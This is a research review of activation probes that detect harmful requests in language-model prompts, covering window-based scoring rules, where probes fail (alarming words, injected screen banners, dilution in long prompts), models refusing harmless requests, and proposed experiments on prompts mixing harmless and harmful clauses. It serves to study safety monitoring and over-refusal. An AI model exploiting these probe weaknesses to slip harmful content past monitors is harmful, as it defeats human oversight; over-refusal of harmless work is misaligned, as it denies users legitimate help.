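Averaging the top eight windows is meant to require high scores in several windows, but neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. A single stray token therefore raises 16 windows equally, and all of the top eight can include it. In the invented example, the stray token would produce a score of 0.106 with either the highest window alone or the average of the top eight. Only the averaging within each window reduces the stray token's effect.

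The method also penalises uneven window scores, but only in harmless training exchanges. He and colleagues left it out for harmful exchanges because evidence of harm may appear in several separate places, and including the penalty there tended to reduce performance.

They report a 35.55% improvement in the share of harmful exchanges caught at a 1% false-alarm rate, but don't make clear whether this is a relative gain or one in percentage points. Results on individual tests suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the test. They measured performance with log-space AUROC, which concentrates on low false-alarm rates and is given here out of 100. On Llama 3.1 8B, attention-weighted rolling means scored 93.4 when the harmless examples were ordinary conversations, close to the new method's 96.0. On a set of conversations about biology, the rolling means scored 19.6 and the new method 68.3. In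 chemistry tests on the same model, the new method had a much smaller advantage over the window method from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, averaging 81.7 against 78.9.

### When the whole context matters

A narrow window works well only if a few adjacent tokens contain enough evidence. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) studied whether an interaction could have serious consequences. This concept is broader than harmfulness, since a harmless request for medical or investment advice can qualify. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on prompts and conversations from six other collections.

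Attention weighting, softmax weighting and the mean performed best. The last-token probe consistently performed poorly, and the maximum and the maximum of rolling means generally underperformed. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that these rules rely on a small part of the text and miss the broader context needed to judge the stakes. The two maximum rules came close to the best probes on a collection of medical dialogues, possibly because specific words were enough to identify the high-stakes ones.

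Length probably contributed as well. He and colleagues report that exchanges in these general high-stakes collections average about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 in their tests on chemical and biological weapons. In a 300-token version of the invented prompt, the 20-token passage would raise the mean to 0.11, so averaging would dilute it less. The high-stakes and Gemini experiments differ in both concept and length, so they don't show how much each factor matters. Testing one concept at several lengths would isolate the effect of length.

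The mean's success on high-stakes prompts doesn't make it a good choice for finding the burglary clause in the soup message, because a rule that uses the whole context also uses the parts that make a request look harmless. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, the attention probe had trouble with a similar prompt that asked for a three-day Barcelona itinerary and then for instructions for harassing people in the street. Putting the harassment request after the itinerary lowered the score.

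### What a high-scoring window tells an operator

When a prompt triggers an alarm, the highest-scoring window shows an operator which tokens produced the score, so it is a sensible place to start reading, especially in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. But the window may not contain anything harmful, because these probes can also respond to alarming words. For example, the high-stakes probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but no longer flagged it after the researchers removed "emergency".

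Attention weights are an even less direct guide. In another example, the high-stakes probe scored "jammer" highest but gave the most weight to "research" and "purposes", so it classified the prompt as low-stakes. A map of those weights would highlight the words that made the prompt look safe.

Training on whole-prompt labels doesn't correct a misplaced window. If every harmful training prompt ends with "Leave out the warnings" and no harmless one does, a probe that gives high scores only to that sentence can classify every training prompt correctly. Its highest-scoring window in harmful prompts would always fall on that sentence, and training wouldn't move it because the labels don't mark which part of a prompt is harmful.

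The problem is easy to see with the maximum. For a prompt with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and predicted probability p, the standard training loss changes with the probe's weights w as follows:

change in loss with respect to w = (p − y) × h(t*)

Here t* is the highest-scoring token. Training adjusts the weights using only the state at that token, whether or not it belongs to the harmful passage. The corrections will tend to cancel if the token appears in harmful and harmless prompts alike, but training will reinforce its high score if it appears mainly in harmful ones. Window rules do the same with a run of tokens.

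In the Gemini tests, Kramár and colleagues inserted harmful requests into long prompts at known positions, but they reported error rates for whole prompts. Researchers could use the same kind of prompt to measure how often the highest-scoring window overlaps the inserted request. In a 1,000-token prompt with a 20-token request, a randomly chosen 20-token window would overlap the request about 4% of the time, so a much higher rate would be good evidence that the probe locates the request. Repeating the test with harmless requests would provide the control missing from Doda's experiment.

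## Whether a refusing model registers which part is dangerous

When a model refuses the message about soup and burglary, it refuses a harmless request along with a harmful one. The closest case researchers have measured is a single harmless request that a model refuses by mistake. If the model's internal states register such a request as harmless, then a model can refuse something without registering it as dangerous. Two studies measured this, and their results appear to conflict.

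### Harmless requests that models refuse

Zhao and colleagues found that the harmless requests Llama 2 refused had negative belief-of-harmfulness scores. They conclude that the model internally represented these requests as harmless but refused them anyway, perhaps because of superficial features of the wording. The result is less clear in Qwen2 and Llama 3. Latent Guard, which uses the sign of this score, wrongly flagged some of the harmless requests those models refused.

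Weng and colleagues divided XSTest's harmless prompts into those a model refused and those it answered. In the three models they plotted, the refused prompts scored higher on average for harm recognition than the answered ones, but lower than AdvBench's harmful requests. The same was true of EvoRefuse, a collection of harmless prompts that look malicious. On this account, the mistake begins when the model partly represents a harmless request as harmful.

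| | Zhao and colleagues | Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Last request token | Last template token |
| What they score | The whole hidden state, averaged over all layers | Attention's updates in a few selected layers |
| Harmless examples behind the score | Alpaca prompts and answered XSTest prompts | Harmless counterparts of harmful requests |
| Finding for refused harmless prompts | Closer to the harmless centre than to the harmful one | Higher scores than answered harmless prompts |

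Both findings could be true of the same prompts. Suppose harmful requests average 0.30 on some harmfulness score, refused harmless requests −0.05 and answered harmless requests −0.20. The refused harmless requests are then on the harmless side of zero, as Zhao and colleagues found, but score higher than the answered ones, as Weng and colleagues found.

The difference in position also matters because a higher "recognition" score may partly reflect the refusal itself. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues found that states at the last template token cluster by whether the model refuses, starting in the early layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, Weng and colleagues take the recognition score from layers 11 to 13 of 32. By those layers, attention could have collected a refusal signal from the other closing tokens.

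Zhao and colleagues' result depends on which prompts define the harmless centre. Suppose a state has three numbers, which measure content shared by all requests, harm, and alarming words. The harmful centre is (1, 1, 1), the average Alpaca prompt is (1, 0, 0), and a refused XSTest prompt is (1, 0, 1). The prompt's score is its cosine similarity to the harmful centre minus its cosine similarity to the harmless centre, so a positive score puts it on the harmful side. If the harmless centre comes from Alpaca alone, the refused prompt scores 0.82 − 0.71 = 0.11. If half of the harmless examples are instead answered XSTest prompts, also at (1, 0, 1), the harmless centre moves to (1, 0, 0.5). The same refused prompt then scores 0.82 − 0.95 = −0.13, which puts it on the harmless side.

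Including answered XSTest prompts in the harmless centre is reasonable, because a harmfulness score should ignore alarming words. But the refused prompts come from the same collection and share its style, which could make their scores negative whether or not the model represented them as harmless. Weng and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing XSTest prompts with each other, although the refused prompts probably have more alarming wording than the answered ones, which weakens the comparison. Scoring the same prompts with both methods at both positions, with no XSTest prompts in the harmless centre, would show how much of the disagreement is real.

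Another experiment by Weng and colleagues suggests that the hidden states on a harmless request's tokens don't determine whether the model refuses it. They reran harmless requests that eight models had refused earlier, and the models refused 89% of them on average. Adding a reminder to be helpful after the request lowered the rate to 60%. Later text cannot change the hidden states on the request's own tokens, so the reminder must have affected what the model computed after them.

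These results don't settle the case of a mixed prompt, because the requests in these experiments are harmless throughout and a single score can describe each of them. A single score at the end of the soup message would misclassify either the burglary (if negative) or the recipe (if positive), and it wouldn't show whether the model had told the two apart.

### The nearest experiments to a mixed prompt

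A limited search of recent preprints found no systematic study that reads or replaces hidden states to compare the harmless and harmful parts of one prompt. McKenzie and colleagues' message about a Barcelona itinerary and street harassment mixes the two, but it is only one example, and their probe gave one score for the whole message. The composite prompt in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* joins harmful text from five categories. It can help show whether a probe for employment scams responds to the part about scams, but it has no harmless part for comparison.

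Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, come closer by testing which tokens of a harmful request can cause a refusal. They ran "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?" through Qwen2.5-3B, then copied hidden states from the bomb prompt into the cake prompt, one token at a time, across three consecutive layers. After each copy, they measured how likely the model was to begin its reply with "I'm sorry".

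Copying states from "How to make a" had no effect because those states are identical in the two prompts. Copying the state at "bomb" had a strong effect from the early layers on. At the question mark, copying did almost nothing in the early layers but had its strongest effect in the middle ones. The effect was weaker over the template tokens that came next and partly recovered at the last one. Across 40 pairs of prompts, the strongest effect beyond the harmful word again came in the middle layers, at the tokens right after it. At tokens further from the word, the effect was strongest in deeper layers.

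This is good evidence that a state near the harmful word can be enough to cause a refusal, but it doesn't show that the model marks that word as the dangerous part. In "How to make a bomb?", the question mark comes right after the harmful word and also ends the request, so the peak there could be a local response to "bomb" or an assessment of the whole question. If the prompt continued with a harmless request, the position right after "bomb" would be far from the end of the prompt.

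The method may also partly explain the weaker effect at the last template token. A state copied there can influence only the reply, while a state copied at the question mark can also influence every template token after it. At some positions, copying changed the model's first word to "I'm", but the model continued with "happy" instead of refusing.

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tests a hidden-state probe on AI agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. The researchers placed a banner with malicious instructions on the screen, and the probe scored those steps near 1 and ordinary steps near 0. It also scored banners with scrambled text near 1. Control banners containing commands averaged 0.83, while a control that only covered part of the screen stayed near 0. The probe had evidently learned to detect text that did not belong on the screen. If the researchers had not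 varied the banner's wording, it would have appeared to locate a harmful passage inside a larger context.

A refusal by itself is even weaker evidence that a model has distinguished harmful from harmless content. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar themes. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. When the same requests were in an unusual text format, it refused 99% of both. In that format, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones. The two models refused harmful requests at similar rates, but only Qwen's refusals still depended much on the content.

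Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the two refusal rates the harm gap. They tried to explain the loss of this gap with probes but withdrew the explanation, so their evidence concerns only behaviour. Their result means that researchers studying mixed prompts need to know how often a model refuses two harmless requests joined in the same way. If it refuses most of those too, its refusal of the soup message is little evidence that it registered the burglary clause as dangerous.

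### Three hypotheses about a two-clause prompt

Consider a message that asks for help with translating a letter and with getting into a neighbour's email, in both possible orders.

- Translation first: "Translate this letter into French and get me into my neighbour's email."
- Email first: "Get me into my neighbour's email and translate this letter into French."

Suppose the model refuses both messages completely, and a researcher has a harmfulness score that works at any token. The researcher reads it at the last word of each clause, "French" and "email". The scores depend on how the model represents harm.

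The model might form a local mark, where the state at the end of a clause reflects whether that clause is harmful. It might instead keep a running verdict, which rises when something harmful appears and stays high afterwards. Or it might form a final verdict, carrying the content of both clauses forward and assessing it only after the request ends.

| Hypothesis | Translation first: "French", then "email" | Email first: "email", then "French" |
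|---|---|---|
| Local mark | Low, high | High, low |
| Running verdict | Low, high | High, high |
| Final verdict | Low, low | Low, low |

When the translation comes first, the local-mark and running-verdict hypotheses predict the same scores. The score at "French" cannot reflect the email clause, which comes later. At "email", both the clause that has just ended and the message so far are harmful. A better probe or more prompts in this order therefore could not separate the two hypotheses.

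When the email clause comes first, the words of the translation clause are still harmless, but attention can now carry information into them from the email clause. The score at "French" should fall back if the signal is local and stay high if the model has carried that information forward.

The same limit on attention determines where a final verdict can appear. The model's state at "email" is the same whether the next token is a full stop or "and", so it cannot depend on whether the request ends there. A verdict that requires the complete request can form no earlier than the final punctuation, and perhaps only at the closing template tokens. A high score at "email" would therefore be evidence against a final verdict in either order, provided that a similar harmless clause did not score just as high. Zhao and colleagues found that t_inst passed their test in all three models when the tokens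 just before it did not. This gives some support to a final verdict, although differences in final punctuation could also explain it.

The answer may lie between a local mark and a running verdict, with a score that stays high for a while and then fades. To measure this, researchers could replace "my neighbour's email" with "my own email" and subtract the two scores at each word:

d(word) = score in the neighbour's version − score in the own version

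carry-over = d("French") / d("email"), with the email clause first

Suppose the scores are 0.9 and 0.2 at "email", and 0.6 and 0.1 at "French". The differences are 0.7 and 0.5, so the carry-over is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. A signal confined to the harmful request would give a carry-over of 0, and one that never faded would give 1. Lengthening the translation request would show how quickly the signal fades.

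A high carry-over could also occur because attention copies information about the words "neighbour's email" into the later states. A harmfulness probe may respond to that information even if the model hasn't classified the request as harmful or harmless. Telling the two explanations apart requires changing the states and observing how the reply changes.

### Prompts for a test

Each clause needs a harmful and a harmless version that differ as little as possible. The letter could be ordinary or blackmail, and the email account could belong to the user or to the neighbour. Combining these versions gives four messages, and the two clauses can appear in either order in each.

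| | "my own email" | "my neighbour's email" |
|---|---|---|
| "this letter" | Neither clause is harmful | Only the email clause is harmful |
| "this blackmail letter" | Only the letter clause is harmful | Both clauses are harmful |

This design keeps a clause's topic and position from revealing its label. Otherwise, a probe could succeed by detecting talk of email if the email clause were always the harmful one, or by detecting position if the harmful clause always came second. A full test would need many such pairs of topics, with some left out of training.

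*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* already uses pairs of this kind for single requests. One asks for help embezzling an employer's funds, and its counterpart asks for help handling those funds honestly. The paper also has a series of five similar requests that grow more harmful, from setting a monthly budget to laundering money. Such a series could show whether a clause's score rises with the seriousness of the request. But a model could identify the harmful versions from the words "embezzle" and "launder" alone. The email clause avoids this problem because "neighbour's" is not an alarming word, but the test should also include harmless requests that contain it, such as one about watering a neighbour's plants.

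The message with two harmless clauses is the baseline that Zhang and colleagues recommend. Shuffling the words of the harmful clause would serve the same purpose as the scrambled banner. If the shuffled clause scored as high as the intelligible one, the probe would be responding to the words or to an interruption in the text rather than to what the clause asks for.

### Probes trained on clause labels

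At the end of each clause, a researcher could ask a probe to predict either of two labels:

- whether the clause that has just ended is harmful
- whether anything harmful has appeared so far

The two labels differ only when a harmless clause follows a harmful one. Training a separate probe on each label would probably not settle much, because the state at "French" contains some information about both clauses. Both probes might succeed, which would show only that both kinds of information are available.

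A better approach is to train one probe on all the clause ends where the two labels agree, then apply it to those where they differ. If the probe's scores at "French" after the harmful email clause are low, the signal it learned is mainly local, whereas high scores mean the signal persists. A text-only classifier should get the same training and the same words up to that point, because it may also tend to follow one label or the other.

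If the model judges harmfulness only after the request has ended, the probe should do no better than the text-only classifier at the end of each clause and outperform it only after the full request. Another probe could be trained at the closing tokens to predict which clause was harmful, using messages with exactly one harmful clause. If this probe succeeded on new topics, and whether the harmful clause came first or second, that would show that the state contains a usable record of the clause's position, which a single harmfulness score cannot provide.

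### Copying one clause at a time

The probes can show what information can be read from the hidden states, and copying hidden states can show what affects refusal. The researcher starts with the harmless message that puts the email request first, "Get me into my own email and translate this letter into French", which the model should answer, and then copies in one clause's hidden states from the version about the neighbour's email, which the model refuses.

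The other clause's states have to stay fixed at their values from the harmless message. If the researcher instead copied the email clause's states at every layer and let all the later tokens update, the model would be reprocessing the harmful message, and it would refuse under every hypothesis. The closing template tokens do need to update, so that the copied states can affect them. The two versions must also have the same number of tokens, so that every state has a counterpart.

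The strength of refusal, R, could be Weng and colleagues' Refusal Evidence Score just before the reply. The share of the effect that a clause transfers is then

share = (R with copied states − R in harmless message) / (R in harmful message − R in harmless message)

Suppose R is −4 in the harmless message and 6 in the harmful one. If copying the email clause raises R from −4 to 3, the share is 7/10, or 0.7. If copying the translation clause raises R only to −3, the share is 0.1.

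| Hypothesis | Copy only the email clause's states | Copy only the translation clause's states |
|---|---|---|
| Local mark | Refusal rises | Little change |
| Running verdict | Unclear, because the later clause still has its harmless states | Refusal rises |
| Final verdict | Refusal rises | Little change |

Copying the translation clause is the more informative step. Its words are the same in both messages, so any effect of copying its states must come from information that attention carried over from the email clause. When the translation clause comes first, its states are identical in both messages, and copying them must change nothing. The researcher can use this to check the procedure, as Hu and colleagues did with the words before "bomb".

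Even if the translation clause accounts for a large share of the effect, its states could simply be carrying information about the neighbour's email, with the model judging harmfulness later, at the closing tokens. To test whether the model has already made a judgment by the clause, the researcher could leave the harmless message unchanged and add only the clause probe's direction to the state at "French". If this caused refusals and random directions of the same length did not, the model would probably be using something like a running judgment of harmfulness.

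Adding the direction at "email", the end of the clause, could also help distinguish a local mark from a final verdict, which make the same predictions in the table. The addition should make the model more likely to refuse if the model marks harmfulness locally, but should have little effect if it reaches a final verdict by separately assessing the clause's content at the closing tokens.

Copying states at every token and layer takes a separate run each time. Attribution patching is a faster approximation, which Yeo and colleagues applied to features in their study of refusal. For hidden states, it multiplies the difference between the two versions by the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each number of the state would change the result:

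estimated effect = (state in harmful message − state in harmless message) · gradient of R

This method can identify promising tokens, but Yeo and colleagues note that it works best when the outcome is a single token and less well for refusals, which span several tokens. So researchers would still have to copy the most promising states and read the full replies.

### Asking which part was the problem

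A researcher could also ask the model which of the two requests it objected to. Zhao and colleagues' inversion question is about the whole prompt, so "Certainly" would be the right answer for both orders of the email message. A question about the individual requests would need four possible answers (the first, the second, both or neither), and the test would need to include all four versions of the message.

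A correct answer would show that the model can identify the harmful clause when asked, but not that it had done so before it refused. The question comes after the message, so the model can use its internal states from both clauses to make a new comparison while processing the question. A model that had represented only the harmfulness of the whole message could refuse first and identify the harmful clause only when asked.

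The answers would be more useful if compared with the results of the copying experiment. If a model names the email clause, and copying that clause also transfers most of the refusal, its explanation fits the cause. If it names the clause just as often when copying it has little effect, the explanation probably comes from rereading the text.

### Answering only the harmless part

Even if the test found a clear local mark on the email clause, the model might still be unable to translate the letter and decline the rest, because a mark the test can detect may not affect the reply. If the mark does cause refusal, it may do so through a general signal at the closing tokens that makes "Sorry" the likely first word but does not limit the refusal to one clause.

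To give a partial answer, the model has to find the dangerous clause, start with the translation, retain its decision about the email request over hundreds of tokens, and decline at the right point. It also has to judge whether the two requests are independent. If the letter is meant to be sent from the neighbour's account, translating it may contribute to the harm, and refusing both requests could be justified even if the model had located the dangerous clause perfectly.

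A partial refusal also does not show that the model identified the harmful clause while processing the prompt. The model could translate the letter and assess the email request only when it reached that part of its reply. Classifying replies by their opening words would wrongly count this one as full compliance, so researchers would have to score the response to each clause separately.

Instructions can help distinguish whether a model locates the harmful part of a prompt from whether it acts on that information. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) lists several system prompts (instructions placed before the user's message), one of which includes "If part of the request is unsafe, decline that part". According to the paper's title, such prompts affect response bias (the general readiness to refuse) more than discriminability (how well a model's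 responses separate harmful requests from harmless ones).

Researchers could make the same comparison with the email message, running it with and without the instruction to decline only the unsafe part. They would train and test the clause probes under both conditions, because an earlier instruction can change every later state. If the mark were equally readable in both conditions but the model translated the letter only with the instruction, the model would have had the information without using it to limit its refusal. If the mark appeared only with the instruction, the instruction would have changed both how the model processed the request and how it replied.
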